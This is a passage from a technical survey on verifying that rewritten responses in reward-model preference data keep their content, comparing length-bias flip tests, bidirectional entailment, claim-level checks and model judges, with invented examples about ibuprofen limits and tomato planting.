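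The classifier might not have needed to compare the content, because the two texts in a content-fixed pair differ in length by design, while those in a length-fixed pair do not. A classifier that looked only at length could separate most of the pairs correctly. It is not known whether this one did. Kim and colleagues used a held-out 5% of the pairs to choose the best version of the classifier, but in their account of its training they give no accuracy figure for those pairs or for pairs that people had checked. The classifier also reads at most 512 tokens, including the prompt and both responses, so it may never see the end of a long answer.

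A filter could work better if it were trained on different examples. A developer could start with rewrites that people have confirmed as sound, then plant errors in copies by deleting conditions, changing quantities or reversing instructions. The sound and faulty examples should have similar lengths and similar word overlap, so that the filter can't rely on either. The final test should use texts from another source, since Frias's combined check seemed to work well until it was tested on rewrites written separately.

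### The flip test

Kim and colleagues use the rewrites that pass the filter in their test for length bias. The flip ratio is the share of content-fixed rewrites that reverse the reference reward model's choice, and it was above one half for 47.43% of the pairs. They call the preferred response A, its content-fixed rewrite A′, its length-fixed rewrite A″ and the other response B. For a length-biased pair, they infer this ranking:

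A″ < A′ = A < B

Inferring how A ranks from how A′ ranks depends on the two having the same content. Kim and colleagues did not measure how this inference can fail, but a hypothetical example shows it. Suppose A is the full ibuprofen answer and B is "Take ibuprofen with food and a glass of water." The reward model correctly prefers A because only A gives the limit. GPT-4o-mini then shortens A to A′, "Take ibuprofen with food when you need it", and the reward model now prefers B. This reversal is reasonable because A′ omits the limit, so the correct ranking is A′ < B < A. Under the test, however, the reversal would count as evidence of length bias, and A would be judged worse than B.

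Using several rewrites protects against random errors but not against errors that shortening tends to cause. If the limit is the easiest detail to cut, most of the short versions will omit it, and the flip ratio will be high for the wrong reason.

The new training pair contains A′ and B, with B labelled the winner. In the ibuprofen example, that label is true even though the inferred ranking is false, so the direct damage is smaller than it first appears. The reward model would learn something about content from this pair, but nothing about length. Kim and colleagues discard the original preference labels, so whether the new labels are generally true depends on how well the reference model judges the new texts.

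The reference model may be a weak judge. Kim and colleagues identify it as OpenLLaMA-3B, which elsewhere in the paper is a general language model with no preference training. If they used it in that state, its scores would be close to arbitrary, and many reversals would be noise. A simple control would be to paraphrase the responses without changing their length and count how often the preference still reverses, since length couldn't cause those reversals.

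The labels on the length-fixed rewrites are also doubtful, because the training data always rank these rewrites below their originals. Some of the instructions ask GPT-4o-mini to add relevant examples. In one published case, the original response discusses a musician's albums and the rewrite adds the names of two hit singles, which doesn't obviously make it worse.

Kim and colleagues report improvements. The table compares an existing reward model with the same model after further training on the new data. The last row shows how language models trained with each reward model performed against Llama 2 7B Chat, adjusted for length.

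| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on RewardBench | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy when people preferred a much shorter response | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate of the resulting language model | 19.0% | 37.2% |

The second row is good evidence that the bias towards length became much weaker, but not that the reward model learned to recognise better content, because guessing would also score about 50%. Accuracy on the four RewardBench categories also moved towards 50%. It ranged from 33.4% on safety to 71.8% on chat before the extra training, and all four categories were between 49% and 53% afterwards. A reward model that had stopped relying on length and had learned little to replace it could produce these results.

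The last row is harder to explain that way. The language model's answers became about 45% shorter and won more often, even without the adjustment for length. Shorter answers alone probably don't account for this, since a competing method called ODIN produced slightly shorter answers and had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%. The new data may well have helped, but the filter can't have contributed much, because it removed less than 1% of the rewrites. Training without it would have used almost the same data.

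## Entailment tests and fact-by-fact comparison

A similarity score can't reliably distinguish a limit from a dose, because the two sentences share most of their words. Entailment models address the problem more directly by estimating whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. They output probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, which add up to 1. Neutral means that the premise neither establishes the hypothesis nor rules it out. These models are usually much smaller than a chatbot, and they learn from sentence pairs that people have labelled, such as those in MNLI.

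Suppose the premise is "Do not take more than 1,200 mg a day unless a doctor tells you to" and the hypothesis is "Take 1,200 mg a day." The correct label is neutral, because the premise allows 1,200 mg but doesn't recommend it. A check that rejected only contradictions would accept this rewrite, even though it turns a limit into a recommended dose, so a content check should reject both neutral and contradiction. *MiniCheck* (2024), which describes a family of small fact-checking models, merges the two labels into "unsupported".

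### The two-way test

To compare an original with its rewrite, the developer runs the model twice:

- Original as premise, rewrite as hypothesis: entailment means the rewriter added nothing.
- Rewrite as premise, original as hypothesis: entailment means the rewriter lost nothing.

The rewrite passes if an entailment model finds that the original entails the rewrite and the rewrite entails the original. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this test to group a language model's answers by meaning, so that they could measure its uncertainty about the answer and not the wording. They put the question before each answer, because "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris." On 300 answers they labelled by hand, the test was right 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Those were short factual answers, which suit an entailment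 model much better than a page of advice.

*BiCon-Gate* (2026) applies the test to rewrites of informal dialogue, and combines the two directions like this:

e = min[P(O entails R), P(R entails O)]

c = max[P(O contradicts R), P(R contradicts O)]

Here O is the original together with the preceding conversation, and R is the rewrite. A good rewrite has a high e and a low c. Taking the minimum prevents a strong result in one direction from making up for a weak one in the other.

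Entailment models tend to be overconfident, so their probabilities need correcting before anyone sets a threshold. *BiCon-Gate* divides the model's internal scores by 4.96, a constant learned from data. This lowers a raw probability of 0.99 (with the rest split evenly between the other two labels) to 0.59. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) keeps a rephrased question only if the entailment score is above 0.75 in both directions and model judges also agree. Without a correction for that particular model, a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three in four pairs with that score are sound.

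The two-way entailment test can also be too strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two correct descriptions of what happens when ice is heated fail the test because they present the information in different orders. It recommends cosine similarity between embeddings as a more tolerant measure, which may be reasonable for answers that a model wrote independently. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), for questions whose answers had more than one meaning, groupings based on two-way entailment matched a person's on about 85% of pairs, and those based on embeddings on 82%. The gap should be wider for rewrites, where a faulty version may differ from a sound one by a single word.

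### Combining scores for a long response

Entailment models learn mostly from single sentences, and they can overlook one bad sentence in a longer text. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example of a news summary whose third sentence has no support in the article. When they gave the model the whole article and the whole summary, it returned a 0.91 probability of entailment. They then scored each sentence of the summary against each sentence of the article:

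| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest score in each column shows the best support that the article offers for that sentence. The third sentence has almost none.

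A developer then has to turn the scores in the bottom row into one decision. Laban and colleagues take the mean, which is 0.67 here, while the minimum is 0.04. On their benchmark of six datasets, the mean gave a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the minimum 68.8%. But the summaries in that benchmark usually had three sentences or fewer, and the researchers chose a separate threshold for each dataset. In a longer text, a single failure lowers the mean less and is easier to miss.

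Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, try a compromise. They give each claim the highest entailment probability found anywhere in the source minus the highest contradiction probability. If any claim scores zero or less, they flag the whole response. Otherwise they take the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), which low scores pull down further than they pull down an ordinary mean. This is how the three rules treat one unsupported sentence in texts of different lengths:

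| Sentence scores | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Nine at 0.98, one at 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Nineteen at 0.98, one at 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the geometric mean rejects the short text and accepts the two longer ones. The rule about scores of zero or less would help if the source contradicted the sentence. In the ibuprofen example, however, the correct label is neutral, which gives a score that could be slightly above or below zero.

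Scoring a rewrite by its lowest-scoring sentence is right in principle, since one faulty sentence can make a tie label false. But this rule also rejects a sound rewrite whenever the model wrongly gives one of its sentences a low score. If that happens for one sound sentence in 20, and the mistakes are independent, the rule will reject 64% of sound 20-sentence rewrites. A developer who can generate more candidates with little compute may accept that, but the rewrites that pass would be disproportionately short or close to the original wording.

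Splitting texts into sentences matters less when the entailment model has better training. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, splitting raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% for a model trained only on MNLI. After additional training on a fact-checking dataset, balanced accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting, and 73.1% when each summary sentence was compared with the whole article.

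### From sentences to claims

Fact-by-fact comparison goes below the sentence, to single claims:

1. Extract every claim from the original and, separately, from the rewrite.
2. Reword each claim so that it makes sense alone. Replace "it" or "this limit" with what the words refer to, and keep any condition attached.
3. Test each claim from the original against the full text of the rewrite, and each claim from the rewrite against the full text of the original.
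4. Compute claim recall (the share of the original's claims that the rewrite supports) and claim precision (the share of the rewrite's claims that the original supports).

Step 3 uses the full text of the other response rather than its list of claims, because an extractor may split the two texts into claims differently or leave something out of one list.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used claim precision to measure the accuracy of biographies written by chatbots. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and counted the share that Wikipedia supported. Sentences were a coarse unit because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score leaves out recall, so a model can raise it by writing less. This would be a serious gap in checking a rewrite,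 because "Take ibuprofen with food" has perfect precision even though it omits the limit given in the original.

The friendlier ibuprofen rewrite fails in both directions:

| Taken from | Claim | Does the other text support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Take ibuprofen with food | Yes |
| Original | Do not take more than 1,200 mg a day unless a doctor tells you to | No |
| Rewrite | Have ibuprofen with a meal | Yes |
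| Rewrite | Take 1,200 mg a day | No |

Recall and precision are both 1/2. Sentence-level entailment should lead to the same conclusion, because the rewrite doesn't support the original's second sentence, and the original only partly supports the rewrite's single sentence.

The exact shares mean little. If the extractor makes the doctor's exception a separate claim, recall falls to 1/3, even though the rewrite hasn't changed. Min and colleagues also assume that every fact has equal weight, which suits biographies better than medical advice. For a pair that will be labeled a tie, checking every unsupported claim is safer than setting a threshold on the share.

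### One lost condition in a longer answer

The next example is also invented. The prompt asks how to grow tomatoes from seed, and the original response is:

> Sow the seeds indoors in March. Keep the pots on a sunny windowsill. Water them when the top of the soil is dry. Move the plants outside in late May if the nights stay above 10 °C. Plant them 50 cm apart. Tie each stem to a stake.

Asked for a warmer tone, the rewriter returns:

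> Seeds start indoors in March, in pots on a sunny windowsill. They need water whenever the top of the soil feels dry. The plants go outside in late May, 50 cm apart, with each stem tied to its own stake.

The rewrite reads well and keeps everything except the condition about the nights. A gardener with a cold spring could lose the plants.

A check that compares single sentences would wrongly flag the rewrite's first and last sentences, because each merges two sentences from the original and no single original sentence entails it. Testing each rewrite sentence against the whole original avoids this. Suppose the model then gives 0.95 to the three sound sentences and 0.10 to the one about May. The minimum is 0.10, but the mean is 0.74 and the geometric mean is 0.54, so the rewrite would pass a threshold of 0.5 on either average.

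When split into claims, the original and the rewrite have six each. The original supports five of the rewrite's six, so precision is 0.83. In an answer with 20 claims, the same error would leave precision at 0.95.

A recall test, which checks for lost content, can miss a dropped condition. For example, the original may advise moving plants outside in late May if the nights are warm, while the rewrite advises moving them whatever the weather. In strict logic, the rewrite entails the original, because its advice covers warm nights too, so it fails only the test for additions. Readers often take "if" to mean "only if", and on that reading the rewrite fails both tests, but a developer can't be sure which reading an entailment model's output will reflect. A rewrite that drops a hedge also fails only the test for additions.

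A pipeline that checks only for missing content could therefore accept the tomato rewrite and let it inherit the original's win. To rule out misleading additions, as the answer standard of Bulian and colleagues requires, the pipeline must also test whether the original entails the rewrite.

The result can also depend on how the extractor handles the condition. If it extracts the condition as a separate claim, such as "The nights should stay above 10 °C before the plants go outside," the rewrite doesn't support that claim, and recall falls to 6/7. If it drops the condition and extracts only "Move the plants outside in late May," recall is perfect. The error still lowers precision in that case, because step 3 tests the rewrite's claims against the original text.

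Fact-checking research has found problems with splitting claims too much and too little. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that splitting lowers accuracy when a checker treats the fragments as complete statements. The loss in accuracy came mainly from forcing claims into fixed slots, and ordinary atomic claims recovered most of it on short claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the model left a statement with several parts whole, then accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts.

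### Errors in claim extraction

A claim the extractor misses never gets tested. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares four extraction methods, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. It measures how many of the extracted claims follow from the source text and how many of the text's verifiable details appear in the claims.

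| Method | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Claimify, the paper's own method, looks like the best compromise for checking facts, but it left out about one detail in eight. If the rewriter drops one of those details, claim recall won't change.

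The restriction to verifiable claims is a bigger problem here. By design, Claimify discards advice, opinions and speculation, because nobody can look up whether they are true. One of its published examples recommends walking or taking public transport instead of renting a car, and Claimify marks the sentence as having no verifiable content. Both sentences of the ibuprofen answer are also advice. An extractor that followed the same rule would return two empty lists, and a program that counted "no unsupported claims" as a pass would accept any rewrite. Claimify also drops a sentence because it uses the word "could", so the comparison might miss a change in certainty.

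Refusals disappear in a similar way. Under Metropolitansky and Larson's annotation guidelines, a statement such as "I'm sorry, I'm unable to respond to this question" contains no factual claim. If a rewriter turned that refusal into general encouragement, both lists could be empty.

These choices are sensible for a system that searches the web for evidence. For comparing two responses, the extraction prompt should cover instructions, limits, conditions, hedges and refusals as well as facts. Each can be written as a statement about the response, such as "The answer advises against taking more than 1,200 mg a day without a doctor's instruction." Unlike a bare command, this gives the entailment model a sentence that can be true or false.

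An extractor can correct mistakes just as a rewriter can. If the original dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067 and the extractor writes 1066, the claim will match a rewrite that silently corrected the date. For this reason, Oukelmoun and colleagues tell their extractor to copy claims word for word. This conflicts with making each claim stand alone, so the best instruction is probably to replace pronouns and similar references with what they refer to and copy everything else.

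Two small audits suggest how often claim extraction goes wrong in specialised answers. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about animal health, reports a manual review of 120 text segments. Eleven (9%) had a problem, including five slight changes of meaning, three claims that needed further splitting and two unresolved references. None had an invented or omitted claim. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports a review of 50 sets of claims that a smaller model extracted from medical answers. Twelve sets had claims split too finely, which did little harm. Invented claims occurred 6% of the time.

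Invented claims are less dangerous in this comparison than missed ones. If the extractor makes up a claim from the original, the rewrite will not support it, so the developer discards a sound pair. The slight changes of meaning that *VetScore* found are more worrying. They had little effect on its overall scores, but they are the kind of change a developer is looking for when comparing two nearly identical texts.

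A claim rewritten to stand alone can lose context that limits its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence in which John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" reads as a complete claim, but it is much broader than the source. Similarly, for tomatoes, "Water the plants when the soil is dry" omits that this means the top of the soil in pots. When a claim is ambiguous, keeping the extra context is safer, even if the result is clumsy.

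### Question-answering variants

In another family of methods, a model turns the claims in one text into questions, answers them from both texts, and compares the answers. Laban and colleagues describe the main versions. FEQA generates questions from the summary to measure precision, an earlier method generates them from the source document to measure recall, and QuestEval does both.

For the ibuprofen pair, the question "Who can tell you to take more than 1,200 mg a day?" detects the change, because the answer is "a doctor" in the original and is missing from the rewrite. "How much ibuprofen is mentioned per day?" does not detect it, because the answer is "1,200 mg" in both. The method therefore depends on which questions are asked, and questions about names and quantities can miss a change in the advice about them.

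In tests by Laban and colleagues, these methods were also less accurate and slower than entailment. QuestEval had a balanced accuracy of 69.4% and processed 23 documents a minute, compared with 74.4% and 433 documents a minute for their best sentence-level method. On a later benchmark, *MiniCheck* reports 66.5% for QAFactEval, a newer question-answering method, and 74.7% for its best small model.

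The idea makes more sense when good questions already exist. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes rewriting test items in the styles of different people, then using a language model to check that each rewritten passage still entails the known answers to its questions. The researchers chose checkers with low false-positive rates, a sensible priority for preference data too, and used the items on which two checkers disagreed to put error bars on the results. A developer whose prompts have known answers could use this method, but it checks only the details that the questions cover.

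### How accurate the checkers are

The main benchmark for these models is LLM-AggreFact. According to its page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, each item has a source text, a claim and a human label for whether the source supports the claim. Most of the claims come from real language-model output, so the errors are natural.

| Checker | Average balanced accuracy | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
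| Sentence-level method without training (SummaC) | 67.9% | 2024 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | 2024 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 2024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 2025 |
| nimble-v4-max, 27 billion parameters | 79.45% | 2026 |
| GauntletScore | 79.51% | 2026 |

The 2025 figure comes from *HalluGuard* (2025). The last two come from *GauntletScore* (2026), by Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the system of the same name. The system asks two or three different models questions about each part of a claim and combines their answers by a fixed rule. Guessing would score 50%. The 2024 figures cover ten datasets and the later ones eleven, so they aren't strictly comparable, but progress has been slow.

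The average does not distinguish between two kinds of error. A rewrite check can miss an unsupported claim and falsely accept the rewrite, or it can reject a supported claim and discard a good pair. Hobbs and Hinson report both rates, along with results for two of their component models used alone. The last column covers news articles with multi-sentence summaries.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Caught in news summaries |
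|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 36.8% |
| Reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 33.3% |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 57.9% |

The news summaries resemble faulty rewrites more than most of the benchmark does, because they are mostly right and contain one wrong detail. Reader A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the full system caught 33. According to Hobbs and Hinson, about half of the system's extra correct verdicts on these summaries depended on reading them one sentence at a time. These rates are rough because there are so few cases, but they fit the example from *SummaC* and are a good reason to check a long rewrite in parts.

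Splitting sentences further, into facts, has less support. In *MiniCheck*'s experiments, it raised GPT-4's average score by 0.3 points and lowered the best small model's by 1.4, and it required two to four times as many tests. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only if each part comes with the evidence relevant to it and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. A rewrite easily meets the first condition, because the evidence is a short text on the same subject. It seems reasonable to split text into sentences by default, and to split a sentence into facts only when it contains several.

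Errors on single claims also compound. If every claim must pass, a sound rewrite with ten claims to check in each direction needs twenty correct verdicts, and a checker that accepts 89.1% of supported claims would pass only 10% of such rewrites. The true figure should be much higher, because matching a rewrite with its original is easier than finding evidence in a long document, and errors tend to cluster. But a developer should measure how often the checker rejects known sound rewrites before requiring every claim to pass.

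Older entailment models also do badly on claims from chatbot answers. When Metropolitansky and Larson checked 80 extracted claims by hand, an off-the-shelf entailment model's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another. A prompted language model's labels differed on five. The entailment model dates from 2020, and a newer small checker would probably have done better.

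### What a list of claims leaves out

Splitting a response into a list of claims loses its order unless the claims state it. "Turn off the power, then remove the cover" and "Remove the cover, then turn off the power" may produce the same two instructions, though only the first text is safe. The extractor can keep the order by writing claims such as "Turn off the power before removing the cover," but only if it detects that the order matters. An entailment test on the whole text is more likely to catch the change, though it may also flag harmless reordering, as with the answers about ice.

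Entailment tests also don't detect changes in emphasis. An allergy warning makes the same claim in the first line as at the end of a long answer, but a hurried reader may miss it at the end. The tests don't detect repetition either, because a response pasted three times in a row entails the original and follows from it.

Changes of tone usually pass an entailment test, as they should when tone is the target attribute. The test therefore can't detect an accidental second change of style, such as curtness in an answer that was only meant to be shorter.

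In a correct solution to a mathematical problem, every step follows from the information in the question, so a rewrite that gives only the answer can pass an entailment test even if a student asked for the working. A claim list works better than whole-text entailment if the checker looks for each step in the text instead of inferring it. Even then, splitting "The file failed to upload because it was too large" into "The file failed to upload" and "The file was too large" loses the fact that the file's size caused the failure.

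Entailment tests and fact-by-fact comparison are not much use for code. A rewriter can break a program but leave a description such as "This function removes duplicates" intact in the surrounding text, so the developer still has to run both versions of the program.

### Errors that the rewrite should keep

Both methods also pass a claim that is false in both texts. This is correct, because the label may depend on the error.

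A content-preservation check should compare the rewrite with the original response, not with facts about the world. Min and colleagues compare claims with Wikipedia, so their method would give a lower score to a rewrite that kept the original's wrong date for the Battle of Hastings, 1067, than to one that silently changed it to 1066. A developer can reuse the claim-splitting part of a fact-checking system, but has to turn off any web search and use the other response as the evidence.

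The checker's knowledge may still interfere with the comparison. A large language model that has learned the date of the battle could mark "1066" as supported even though the original says 1067. Small entailment models have learned fewer facts, which may be an advantage. The developer can also test for this problem by planting errors in originals, correcting them in copies, and counting how many copies the checker accepts.

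### Cost per pair

Suppose the original and the rewrite each have eight sentences and 30 claims, which is about what Min and colleagues found in biographies of 110 to 150 words. These are the numbers of model runs needed to test both directions:

| Method | Claim-extraction calls | Entailment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text against whole text | 0 | 2 |
| Each sentence against the whole other text | 0 | 16 |
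| Each sentence against each sentence | 0 | 128 |
| Each claim against the whole other text | 2 | 60 |
| Each claim against chunks of several sizes | 2 | Up to 1,860 |

The last row follows Oukelmoun and colleagues, who divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts and test every claim against up to 31 chunks. They designed this for long documents, and most of the chunks would be redundant for an eight-sentence response. Their entailment model is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, so claim extraction, which needs a language model, can still be the slower step.

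The choice of checker affects the price more than the number of tests does. For about 13,000 claims, *MiniCheck* puts the cost at $0.24 with its best small model and $107 with GPT-4. At those rates, 60 tests for one pair would cost about a tenth of a cent with the small model and 49 cents with GPT-4. The total for 100,000 pairs would be roughly $110 or $49,000, before the cost of extracting the claims. Prices have changed since 2024, and the benchmark's source texts are often longer than a chatbot response, so the ratio is more informative than the amounts. The small model's tests would cost about as much as the rewrite did for Reber and colleagues.

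A developer can test every sentence for entailment in both directions on every pair, and extract claims only from the rewrites that pass. Claim extraction is most worthwhile for prompts about medicines, money or repairs, where a single condition can decide which answer is better. A prompted judge, which reads both texts at once, can then check any claims where the verdict was close.

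## Model judges of equivalence

A model judge compares the full original with the full rewrite, so it can catch changes that comparing lists of claims would miss, such as two safety steps in the wrong order. A developer can also tell it which differences to ignore. But its verdict depends heavily on the wording of those instructions, and model judges are much better at finding altered claims than missing ones.

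### Kinds of verdict

The simplest prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer. *FactCorrector* (2026), a system for correcting factual errors, has a judge write a short explanation before classifying two statements as equivalent or not. One of the five worked examples in its prompt treats shortening "a red car" to "a car" as a change of meaning. Another treats a cat lying on a mat as equivalent to a cat sleeping on it, which could teach the judge to overlook small changes of fact.

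*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has more explicit criteria for comparing a reworded question with the original. The two questions must entail each other, the reworded one must keep all key information, and both must have the same correct answer.

With a graded prompt, the judge gives a score instead, so the developer can choose how strict to be. But the score doesn't show what changed. A 90 out of 100 could mean slightly looser wording throughout or one reversed instruction.

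A judge can also list the differences before giving its verdict, which shows the developer why a rewrite failed. The list must come first to affect the verdict, because a language model writes its output in order. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), the judge gives its answer before its rationale, so the rationale can't affect the answer unless the model reasoned before answering.

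### A sample rubric

This rubric is for a rewrite that should change only the tone. The judge sees the prompt and two texts, A and B, and quotes the words that differ under each heading, or writes "none":

1. Numbers: does every number have the same value, unit and role in both texts? A role could be a limit, a minimum or a recommended amount.
2. Negation: do both texts forbid, deny or decline the same things?
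3. Conditions: does every "if", "unless" or "only" apply to the same advice in both?
4. Certainty: do both texts express the same confidence in each claim?
5. Only in A: does A have a claim, instruction or warning that B lacks?
6. Only in B: does B have one that A lacks?

The judge outputs "different" if any of these differences could change what a reader believes or does, and "same" otherwise. It ignores tone and doesn't correct or rank the texts.

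Here is the rubric applied to the ibuprofen answer (A) and the friendly rewrite that turns the limit into a dose (B):

| Heading | A | B | Difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1,200 mg is a limit | 1,200 mg is the dose | Yes |
| Negation | "Do not take more than" | Nothing forbidden | Yes |
| Conditions | "unless a doctor tells you to" | None | Yes |
| Certainty | Direct instructions | Direct instructions | No |
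| Only in A | A daily limit | | Yes |
| Only in B | | An instruction to take 1,200 mg a day | Yes |

The headings overlap on purpose, so a judge that misses the error under one may find it under another. The sound rewrite tells the reader to "stay within 1,200 mg daily unless your doctor advises otherwise" and should pass.

### How judges score one planted change

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) measured how seven models score a small change in meaning. They took Wikipedia passages of 1 to 19 sentences and altered one sentence in each by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name, place or date. Each model then scored the altered passage against the original from 0 to 100.

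All seven models gave their lowest scores to negations and their highest to swaps of "and" and "or", but the scores varied between models. When the passage was a single sentence, GPT-4o gave a sentence and its negation an average score of 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 52. Swaps scored 37 points higher than negations with GPT-4o, but only 5 or 6 points higher with the three GPT-5.6 models.

Similarity scores are much less useful for long passages. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. A developer who set the threshold at 90 with GPT-4o and then upgraded the judge would start accepting almost every such reversal. The newer model may still have detected the negation, because changing one sentence in 19 leaves about 95% of the passage the same, and a high similarity score is then reasonable.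 But similarity is the wrong thing to ask about when assigning a tie label, since one reversed sentence can make the label false.

The prompt also changes the scores. With the standard prompt, which describes each quarter of the scale, Gemma 4 gave negations an average of 81. Without those descriptions the average rose to 91, and with a rubric based on equivalence it fell to 64. Even under that stricter rubric, Gemma put 75% of the conjunction swaps in the band for "completely equivalent" texts. Such swaps can change the meaning, since someone who owns only one of the documents can comply with "Bring your passport or your driving licence" but not with "Bring your passport and your driving licence".

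Aksoy and colleagues also tried a more formal method, in which Gemma reduced each passage to subject–relation–object triples and a program counted exact matches. Identical passages averaged only 58 out of 100 because Gemma extracted different triples each time. Comparisons between two lists of claims have the same problem.

These experiments measure how much a score changes, not whether a judge is right. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, come closer to testing accuracy. They paraphrased 100 reference answers and then made four increasingly damaged versions of each, so a good checker's score should fall at every step. A perfect linear relationship between score and damage would give a correlation of −1. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 as a judge with a single prompt. When the same model only split the answers into claims and a small entailment model checked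 them, the correlation was −0.83. The advantage of checking claims separately therefore doesn't come only from using a better language model, though current judges may do better than Llama 3.3.

### Missing content

Judges have particular trouble with omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed lines and false alarms) of about 73%, and GPT-4.1-mini had 30%. Both reached nearly 99.5% when asked to find inserted lines instead. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter, which made them unusually easy to spot, but the gap is still striking given that the models had both texts.

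Fu and colleagues suggest that this happens because attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. A developer can't add placeholders to a rewrite without already knowing what is missing.

These were 2025 models, but Fox, Markham and colleagues found the same asymmetry (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). Their judges compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The test set had 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered, each paired with a clean version. The table shows how often a judge scored the faulty note below the clean one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance.

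| Judge | Added or altered fact | Removed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about accuracy only, yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Asked about accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Asked about both, score from 0 to 10 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Asked about both, eight scores combined | 0.939 | 0.634 |
| Answers a checklist of about 25 items | 0.744 | 0.647 |

Asking the judge about completeness helped a little, and so did asking it eight times. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking whether each one was in the note helped more. A simple version of this method, with about 62 facts per consultation, scored 0.817 on removed facts. When notes were judged individually, without a paired version for comparison, a more careful version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that told the judge to list the facts first, with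 room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Those low detection rates probably understate how well judges would do on style rewrites. A clinical note legitimately leaves out much of a conversation, whereas a rewrite meant to change only the tone should keep all the content. Fox and colleagues also ran most of their judges without reasoning, to keep costs realistic. The direction of the result should still hold for style rewrites. A developer can number the sentences of the original and have the judge quote where the rewrite covers each one, so that the judge does a series of lookups instead of answering "Is anything missing?"

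An incomplete list can make a judge miss faults it would otherwise catch. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to find citations of internet standards that had been replaced, and gave them a record of replacements with some entries missing. Of the 24 faults whose entries were missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the texts alone but only one when it also had the record. GPT-5.5 caught 23 without the record and nine with it. The judges apparently took a missing entry as evidence that nothing was wrong.

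A claim list will probably have gaps too, since even a good extractor left out about one detail in eight. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most of the differences they had been missing, but false alarms also returned. It seems best to warn the judge that the list may be incomplete and to follow the list with an open question about any other differences.

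### Agreement with people

Raw agreement can make a judge of rewrites look better than it is, because most rewrites are sound. Suppose that people reject 6 of 100 rewrites. A program that accepts everything agrees with them 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Both agreement terms are 0.94 for that program, so its kappa is zero.

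In *Brittlebench* (2026), experts judged whether rewording a benchmark question had changed or removed information needed for the correct answer, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. On a larger sample of 2,400 questions, GPT-5 found only five failures. If it flagged failures as rarely on the questions that the experts read, nearly all of the disagreements must have been failures that it missed. GPT-5 could therefore reach 94% agreement while catching very few failures. In a separate comparison on a five-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.678 with people's, which is better evidence that a judge can recognise degrees of change.

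Low kappas should also be interpreted carefully. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found lower chance-corrected agreement on how well rewrites preserved their source than on the rewrites' tone, because most preservation scores were high and varied little.

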